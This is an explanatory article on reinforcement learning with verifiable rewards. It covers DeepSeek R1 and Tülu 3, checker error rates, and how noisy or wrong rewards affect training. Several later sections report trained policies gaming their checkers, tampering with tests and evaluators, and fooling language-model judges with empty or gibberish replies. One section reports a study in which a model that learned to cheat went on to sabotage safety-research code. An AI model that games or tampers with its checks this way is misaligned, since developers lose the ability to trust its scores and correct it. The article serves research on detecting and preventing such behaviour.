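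Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. Responses became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the late improvement probably depended on the higher limit.

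These gains came from training a base model that was already strong. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek believes that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning, which the reward can bring out. Lambert also notes that several sources consider this kind of training viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

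### Where R1 kept reward models

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, neither of which affected its reward. Its training also focused on reasoning, so it was weaker at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built the final model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages to fix these problems.

The developers first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand examples of readable reasoning. They then ran reinforcement learning with the rules and an additional reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance on code, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for readability. Next, they sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned again on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 other examples.

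In the last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek still used rules to reward answers to reasoning questions, but used a preference reward model for general questions. It trained this model to reward helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, to reduce the length bias that earlier reward models had learned. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

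The helpfulness model scored only the final answer shown to the user, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model scored the reasoning as well. DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that learned rewards were feasible at this point only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. DeepSeek did not test the stages in another order.

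This last stage changed general behaviour far more than mathematics. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares responses to everyday requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent. R1 uses checkers for questions that have a definite answer and reward models for the rest.

### Tülu 3 and the name RLVR

Two months before R1, the US-based Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of models with their training data and code. Lambert, who led the project, recalls that the team first planned to call its method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The name didn't quite fit, because some tasks have no single true answer. Many programs can pass the same tests, and many texts can meet a limit of 100 words. The word "verifiable", which replaced "ground truth" in the name, covers these cases too.

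The training objective keeps the KL penalty from RLHF. Lambert and colleagues collected about 30,000 prompts from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH and from a set of instructions with checkable constraints. For each type of constraint, they wrote a function that tests whether a response satisfies it. They trained with PPO and gave a penalty of −10 to any response that reached the length limit without ending.

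The best results came from starting PPO's value function as a copy of a general reward model, but adding that model's scores to the checker's reward seemed mostly to introduce noise.

Each model had already gone through fine-tuning and a stage of training on preferences. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, before and after RLVR:

| Model size | GSM8K | MATH | Following constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
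| 8 billion | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| 70 billion | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
| 405 billion | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

Most of these gains are small, and those of the 8-billion-parameter model may be slightly overstated, since the team chose that model's final version partly by its MATH and constraint-following scores. That model's safety score also fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

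R1-Zero gained more than 60 points on AIME. R1-Zero and Tülu 3 differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but Tülu 3 trained much less. Its largest run used about 12,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. The 70-billion-parameter run also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning. Tülu 3 also aimed to improve particular skills while keeping the model's other abilities, which Lambert considers its main advance over earlier work such as STaR.

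That aim explains an apparent contradiction about over-optimisation. Lambert writes in his textbook that models are robust to it in mathematics and code. Yet he and his colleagues report over-optimisation in Tülu 3. With a weaker KL penalty, policies moved further from the starting model, and their average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some of the small models reached 89.4 per cent on GSM8K but did worse elsewhere. An answer key can reward arithmetic accurately while the model gets worse at tasks the key doesn't cover.

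### What a task must supply

Every checker needs a reference answer, tests or a formal statement, and the task must call for a response that a program can check. DeepSeek could not construct a dependable rule for scoring writing, so for writing tasks it used human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It considers extending this training to such tasks an open problem.

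Checking also has to be fast, since a long training run needs millions of scores. Even ordinary rule-based checks took enough time that DeepSeek scheduled them to overlap with other work. Testing a change to a large software project takes much longer, so DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering. R1 solved 49.2 per cent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. This improvement was far smaller than the one on competition programming.

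The right answer should be hard to guess. If the policy guesses at random on a question with four options, a group of 16 responses contains four correct ones on average, and GRPO reinforces those four as if the model had reached them by reasoning. DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight options, so guessing was a bigger problem for them than for its mathematics questions.

Finally, the policy has to succeed sometimes. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't get their method started with GPT-2 even on simple addition, because the model produced too few correct answers to learn from. DeepSeek avoided this problem by starting from a model that already solved about one AIME problem in six.

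### What developers disclose

The most detailed public accounts of these rewards come from developers who release their models. Lambert's textbook lists 26 technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, of which 24 came with model weights but only 10 with all or most of the training data. Developers can describe their checker as an answer matcher without releasing the data and code others would need to measure how often it is wrong. Lambert also warns that a team may have used a technique without mentioning it.

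None of the 26 reports comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although Lambert names OpenAI's o1 as one of the first models successfully trained this way. There is therefore much less public evidence about how these companies divide their rewards between checkers and learned models in 2026 than there is about R1 or Tülu 3.

Failed runs are also under-reported. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes published runs as the small fraction that worked. The book covers training on one or a few GPUs with rewards computed by programs, and includes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

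## When checkers are wrong

A checker gives a false positive when it rewards a wrong response, such as a query that returns the right number by luck. It gives a false negative when it fails to reward a correct one, such as "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". The harm these errors do depends partly on how common they are, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### How much signal survives random errors

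Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the checker rewards. Let b be the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. If the errors are random, a correct response earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. If a checker rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones, J is negative.

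To see why J scales the learning signal, let r be the reward a perfect checker would give, either 1 or 0. The real checker's average reward is then a + J · r. A policy gradient subtracts a baseline, the policy's average reward on the prompt, which also contains the constant a. The subtraction cancels a and leaves J times the advantage a perfect checker would have produced. If a is 5 per cent and b is 10 per cent, J is 0.85, so the average update still points in the right direction but is 15 per cent smaller.

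Suppose a policy with 10 per cent accuracy writes 1,000 responses, and the checker rewards 90 of the 100 correct responses and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. Only two thirds of the rewarded responses are then correct. Training can still work because it also uses the 855 wrong responses that received no reward. The average reward is 0.135, so the average advantage is 0.765 for a correct response and −0.085 for a wrong one.

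Expert iteration could recover too. If fine-tuning made the model reproduce the rewarded responses exactly, its accuracy would rise from 10 to 67 per cent in one round and to 97 per cent in the next.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In this example, the errors raise that standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.34, so the signal is about 75 per cent of its error-free strength instead of 85 per cent.

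All of this assumes that the errors are random. Suppose instead that the 45 rewarded mistakes share an unusual format, and that the checker accepts anything in that format. At the start, a is still 5 per cent. But a wrong response in the format always earns a reward of 1, while a correct response in an ordinary format earns 0.9 on average. As the policy learns to use the format, a rises towards 100 per cent.

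### Measured error rates

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four mathematics checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection of a rewrite was a false negative. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites, counting only the kinds of answer that each one claims to handle. Two of the checkers were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9 per cent of the rewrites.

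With the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of these rejections, while difficult notation caused few. A full stop after the answer could be enough for a rejection. Another checker, built on SymPy, returned no verdict on 12.7 per cent of the rewrites but judged all the others correctly. However, because its tolerance was one part in 10,000, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

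Models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so Xin's percentages are not values of b for a training run. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives on a model's actual responses to MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Huang and colleagues' measurements of other rule-based checkers on mathematics imply similar average false-negative rates, from 7 to 14 per cent.

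*TinyV* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher figure. According to Gupta and Joshi, its audit of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker found that 38.5 per cent were correct. This is a share of the rejections, whereas b is a share of the correct responses, so converting it to b requires the policy's accuracy. If there were no false positives, b would be about 7 per cent for a policy that was right 90 per cent of the time and about 63 per cent for one that was right half the time.

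Test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, 80-fold, and models' measured success rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used an automated attacker to search for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests, and found one for 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That figure is the share of tasks with a weakness, which an ordinary policy may rarely come across.

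Replacing weak tests can introduce tests that reject correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write replacements, 61.9 per cent of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### Random flips

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors should do over a whole GRPO run. In the simplest version of their theory, w is the share of the policy's responses that are wrong, and it changes at the rate

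change in w = −η · (J / σ) · w² · (1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy gives both right and wrong responses, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong responses eventually disappear, and the checker's errors affect only how quickly this happens. If J is negative, wrong responses replace right ones.

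They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and randomly flipping the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs for each setting:

| False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
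| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of J determines the direction of change. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. Even if they would, a developer with a noisy checker and a fixed budget would finish with a worse model. More training might not close the gap if the objective includes a KL penalty. In the theory, the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to the starting model.

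False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The paper links this to its formula for the last phase of training, but that formula predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. Division by σ may explain the result better. When the policy is usually wrong and the checker makes only false negatives, rewards are rare and σ is small, so each reward counts for more.

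In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for entire questions, so that every correct response to a flipped question lost its reward and every wrong one gained it. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40 per cent of questions flipped, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 per cent without flips. At 50 per cent flips, where J is 0, it learned nothing.

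Other models tolerated less noise, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without PPO's clipping, which seems to explain part of the loss.

### Wrong reference answers

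A checker can also be wrong because its answer key is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the references. When every reference was wrong, the model finished 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct references, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

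The training reward did not reveal this. It was on average 149 per cent higher with wrong references than with correct ones, because the model could easily reproduce its own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the trained model also solved fewer problems than before training.

A single question illustrates the difference from random flips. Suppose a policy answers the cookie problem from GSM8K correctly, with 6, 30 per cent of the time, answers 0.5 40 per cent of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the remaining 30 per cent. If the answer key says 0.5, no correct response is rewarded, so b is 100 per cent. Of the wrong responses, 40 in every 70 are rewarded, so a is 57 per cent. J is therefore −0.57, and training pushes the policy towards its most common mistake.

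On one of Lv's flipped questions J is even lower, at −1, but the reward goes to every wrong answer rather than to one in particular. If the flipped questions are a random selection, their updates have little in common, and updates from the clean majority of questions can outweigh them. A model's own mistakes are more likely to share a cause, such as skipping unit conversions, and training can then strengthen that habit across many questions.

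Part of the conflict also comes from how the papers describe similar losses. Lv's model lost 3.8 points with 40 per cent of questions flipped. With half the references wrong, every algorithm Zhu and Kang tried finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct references. Lv and colleagues call training robust because the loss is small compared with a gain of 67 points, while Zhu and Kang call noise destructive because they compare the result with what clean data would have achieved. The models and settings differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

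One of Zhu and Kang's results fits neither account. When they used random integers as reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A policy should almost never match a random integer, so it should receive few rewards and learn almost nothing.

They also studied errors made by people. They checked 600 questions from BIRD, a training set for writing database queries, and found mistakes in 372. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original questions than on the corrected ones. This is the strongest evidence here that cleaning an answer key is worthwhile, because the errors are real and the comparison uses the same set of questions.

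### Gains from random rewards

The apparent finding in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) that accurate rewards hardly matter depends on the model and the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, but Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model's gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

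A random reward has a J of 0, so its average policy-gradient update should be zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to PPO's clipping, which they argue makes training favour responses that are already probable. Qwen's mathematics models often reason by writing code, which is useful, and if this explanation is right, the random reward only made them do it more often. Choshen's translation model had similarly improved when every output received a reward of 1.

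*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Contamination explains why gains disappeared on newer problems, but it doesn't by itself explain how a random reward brings out memorised answers.

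*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) disputes both explanations. It finds gains in other model families and argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved.

Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from training on wrong answers alone. Zhu and Kang examined those data and found that 16.4 per cent of the "wrong" answers were right. The checker had rejected them either because the problem had several valid answers or because it failed to recognise an equivalent form. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, the remaining gain was about what a reward for formatting alone would produce.

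This dispute affects research on noise more widely because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Any claim that a Qwen model tolerates a noisy checker on MATH-500 therefore needs a control run with random rewards, as the translation experiments did.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers, so they could record both the reward the policy received and the reward it should have received. The errors were either random or systematic (dependent on some feature of the response). The models started at about 20 per cent accuracy and could reach about 90 per cent with the perfect checker.

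| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls below the clean run |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | Accuracy collapses |

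The policies learned to avoid the systematic false negatives. When the checker rejected answers in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. The other model learned to write in a way that the language detector misclassified.

Systematic false positives had much worse effects. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6 per cent with the perfect checker, 64.3 per cent with the polite word and 0.6 per cent with the programming language. In both flawed runs, the policy learned to earn the reward without a correct answer. It added the polite word to mostly sound reasoning in the first run, and in the second it wrote what looked like a program and then made up the output.

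Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to responses containing the trigger. Suppose that 20 per cent of all responses are correct, but only 10 per cent of those with the trigger. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the conditional advantage is (0.1 − 0.2) / 0.4, or −0.25. Rewarding the trigger then also rewards a worse way of solving the problem.

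In the experiments, triggers that were common from the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, because the policy soon earned the full reward whether or not its answers were right. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because sound responses replaced them before the policy had learned to exploit them.

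A checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. When the researchers halved the accepted range by allowing errors on one side only, the checker made fewer mistakes, but the final accuracy was lower, apparently because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

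Planted errors are easy to trigger by design, but natural ones may be harder to trigger. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found evidence of this in the incomplete tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points compared with stricter ones, yet accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points. False positives did not become more common in any of the three model families. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but a bug that escapes the tests for one exercise probably has little in common with a bug that escapes another's, which would leave the policy with no general habit to learn.

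A single loophole that works on many problems is more dangerous. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026), models had to find a logical rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the checker only tested whether the answer produced the right labels. Gupta and Joshi report that trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks. The measured reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250. The result resembles over-optimisation of a reward model, even though the checker was a short deterministic program.

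### Tampering with the tests

A policy that can write to the files that score it can change the tests themselves, not just exploit gaps in them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an environment that allowed such changes and separately recorded whether the task had been solved. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of eight models learned to tamper during reinforcement learning, and their true performance stopped improving.

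Researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained tampering. Two of the six began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The sample is small, but it shows that a few bad examples in fine-tuning can lead a model to tamper in a later stage of training. The remedy was simple in this case, because the researchers could remove the examples that failed the real task.

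A low rate of tampering early in training is only weak evidence that the rate will stay low. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy's first attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed and stopped, but they later resumed and succeeded. This happened most readily when the policy rarely earned rewards legitimately. Problems that are too hard waste computation and may also make tampering more likely.

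Anthropic studied the wider effects of learning to cheat in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in vulnerable coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests, such as by cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts improved its behaviour in chats, but the problems persisted in agentic tasks.

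Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread, even though the model still cheated. The researchers think the model otherwise associates cheating with misconduct in general. Because they supplied the information about cheating, the experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat but provides little evidence about how often models discover it unaided.

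### Correcting the reward for known errors

If a developer knows a and b, a simple formula removes the bias from random errors:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / J

If a is 5 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the formula changes an observed reward of 1 to 1.12 and an observed reward of 0 to −0.06. The average corrected reward, taken over the checker's errors, is then exactly 1 for a correct response and exactly 0 for a wrong one. The variance of the corrected reward grows as J shrinks, because the formula divides by J.

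In GRPO, this correction has no effect if the developer applies it before computing advantages. Subtracting the group mean cancels the shift by a, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the division by J. As Gupta and Joshi explain, such methods therefore correct the advantages after computing them. Another version needs only b, which the developer can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejections to a small verifier model. This version improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

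The correction assumes that all correct responses are equally likely to be rejected. Wrong references violate this assumption because they cause errors on some questions and none on others. Zhu and Kang gave the correction the true error rates, and it still brought no consistent improvement. On the BIRD questions, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data.

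### A second check on rejections

TinyV uses a small language model to recheck only the responses that the rule-based checker has rejected. This targets the most common error of answer matchers, which is rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points for only about 6 per cent more time per training step.

The second check can only add rewards, so it lowers b but may raise a. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses with 10 per cent accuracy, if the second model accepts 80 per cent of the wrongly rejected responses and 5 per cent of the correctly rejected ones, b falls from 10 to 2 per cent and a rises from 5 to almost 10 per cent. J improves slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88, but the share of rewarded responses that are correct falls from 67 to 53 per cent.

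If all the errors are random, the higher J should make learning slightly faster, although Rad and colleagues' results suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. If the policy can learn which wrong answers the second model accepts, the new false positives may become more common. Xu and colleagues did not report TinyV's false-positive rate, so the evidence supports using it to reduce false negatives but does not rule out this risk.

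### Testing checkers before and during training

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many strange or malformed inputs to see where it fails. Ray generated wrong responses designed to fool a checker and ran them through a careless version of the checker and a strict one. Any response that only the careless version accepted pointed to a possible bug.

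The careless checkers accepted 83 per cent of the wrong mathematics responses, 87 per cent of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56 per cent of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none of them. Ray introduced the bugs deliberately, so these rates don't measure how checkers perform in real use. The step-by-step repairs are more informative. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83 to 23 per cent, and stricter comparison of numbers reduced it to zero.

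Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Ray describes this as a trade-off because the stricter checker could parse fewer formats, but both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses, so the test showed no increase in false negatives. Ray did not train a language model in these experiments, but a simple learning procedure that chose among prepared responses did find and exploit the bugs.

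Gupta and Joshi report that examining 16 sampled programs per exercise was enough to predict which MBPP tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) goes further and uses an audit before training to predict what kind of outcome a run will have. In its setting, written rules determine both the right decision and the reasons for it, but few tasks have such rules.

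Tests before training can't cover responses that the policy has not yet learned to write, so a developer also needs checks during the run. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the information available in ordinary training generally isn't enough to identify which rewarded responses are wrong. They propose auditing some responses with a more trustworthy check and using the results to correct the training signal. In their experiments, partial audits reduced the rewarded errors and increased the share of correct responses.

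How often such checks are needed depends on the error. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on one training step in ten, runs that would have stalled mostly recovered. Runs that would have collapsed needed it on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so their outputs could satisfy both checkers.

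## Language models as verifiers

If the answer key gives an angle as π/4 and a model answers 45°, a person can see that the two agree, but a program needs a rule for converting degrees to radians. It needs another rule to accept "180 minutes" when the key gives "3 hours". Nobody can write a rule for every such case, so some developers have a language model compare the answers.

### Judging an answer against a reference

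A model-based verifier usually receives the question, the reference answer, and either the policy's whole response or only its final answer. It is prompted to output "yes" if the two answers are equivalent and "no" otherwise, and the training software converts these outputs to rewards of 1 and 0.

A model-based verifier is given a reference answer, so it only needs to determine that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Even a small model can therefore check answers to problems it could not solve. Outcome reward models, such as Zhang and colleagues' generative verifiers, have a harder task because they are given no reference answer. They have to judge whether 45° is right, which may require solving the problem.

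The simplest model-based verifier is a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt, but developers can also fine-tune a model for the task. Researchers call a verifier discriminative if it only states a verdict, and generative if it writes its reasoning first. Developers have used both kinds in training. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 received rewards from both an outcome reward model and a generative reward model.

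Running a language model on every response takes a lot of compute, and a program handles most easy cases well. Some developers therefore use a hybrid verifier, in which the language model checks only the responses that a program has rejected, as in TinyV.

### What rule-based checkers miss

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared these designs on mathematics. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four datasets and had GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 labels from these datasets and a science dataset, and agreed with nearly all of them.

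The researchers measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Precision was at least 98 per cent for every rule-based checker on every dataset. Recall varied much more. The table gives it in per cent for answers written by a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
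|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

On the science questions, two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct answers. The checkers' recall was also lower on answers from reasoning models than on answers from weaker models, apparently because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers have more equivalent forms. In one example, the answer key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model wrote out the equivalent formula. A developer who measures a checker's false-negative rate at the start of training may therefore underestimate the rate later on.

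Huang and colleagues then gave several language models the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without special training recognised 59 per cent of the correct answers among them (recall), and 79 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct (precision). General-verifier, a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, had 86 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision.

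A small model can do worse than a program if it judges every answer by itself. On DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted only 77.4 per cent of the correct answers, because it sometimes reasoned too long about simple comparisons. Math-Verify accepted 93.5 per cent, and the two combined accepted 96.8 per cent. Combining them also raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong, from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent.

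Other measurements are less favourable to model-based verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that one language model had a false positive rate of 33.6 per cent and a false negative rate of 16.2 per cent on MATH-500. Those rates give a J of about 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker in the same study. Even in a hybrid, such a model would add many false positives.

### Two verifiers in training

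Huang and colleagues tested whether higher recall helps in practice by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. With Math-Verify alone, the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0. With the hybrid that used the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score rose to 57.3, a gap that longer training did not close, but training took 25.7 per cent more time.

The researchers next tried to improve the small verifier by fine-tuning it on its own written judgements. They had it judge answers to 1,000 DeepScaleR problems and kept about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. After fine-tuning, its recall on the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and its precision from 68 to 73 per cent. These gains should have made it a better source of rewards.

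In reinforcement learning it was a worse one. After about 450 steps the training reward shot up, while the reward according to GPT-4o later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single meaningless character or a long stretch of gibberish, and the verifier accepted this as equivalent to the reference. The same thing happened on two other datasets:

| Training data | Test | Before training | Math-Verify alone | Hybrid, not exploited | Hybrid, exploited |
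|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The unexploited hybrid used general-verifier on the last two datasets. The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate the damage. The final model of the exploited DeepScaleR run was much worse than the checkpoint that scored 55.6.

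Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier, in the hybrid. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was still at its highest, 21.7 per cent, in the final steps, compared with a best of 20.4 per cent in their other DeepScaleR runs.

The researchers suggest that a generative verifier is easier to mislead because the policy's text can steer the reasoning that comes before the verdict. Training on yes-or-no labels may also teach a discriminative verifier to ignore features that don't affect correctness. The two training runs can't establish this by themselves, since xVerify-3B was twice the size of the exploited verifier and had different training data. But a version of xVerify with 0.5 billion parameters was also hard to fool with prepared attacks, so size is an unlikely explanation.

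The attacks were 13 types of worthless answer, such as lone symbols, gibberish and text insisting that the answer is correct. The paper's main text gives results for six types, and neither version of xVerify accepted more than about 1 per cent of any of them. The exploited verifier accepted 29.5 per cent of the lone symbols. The untrained model it came from accepted 23.6 per cent, but the policy never exploited that model. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the vulnerability.

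Chance may also have played a part. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained on MATH against a language-model judge with ten random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, so one successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

### Judges that accept empty replies

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the same failure in a much larger verifier. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the reference answer for every question. During training, the policy's responses shrank to stock phrases of fewer than 30 tokens that introduced a solution but never gave one, and the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26 per cent of outputs ended up as one such phrase.

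The researchers then tried ten content-free replies, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on a range of judges and five benchmarks. Every acceptance was a false positive. Gupta and Joshi give average false positive rates of 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6 for GPT-4o and 6.0 for OpenAI's o1. Larger models did not reliably accept fewer of the replies. On one benchmark covering many subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 9.0 per cent and the 72-billion-parameter version accepted 51.4 per cent.

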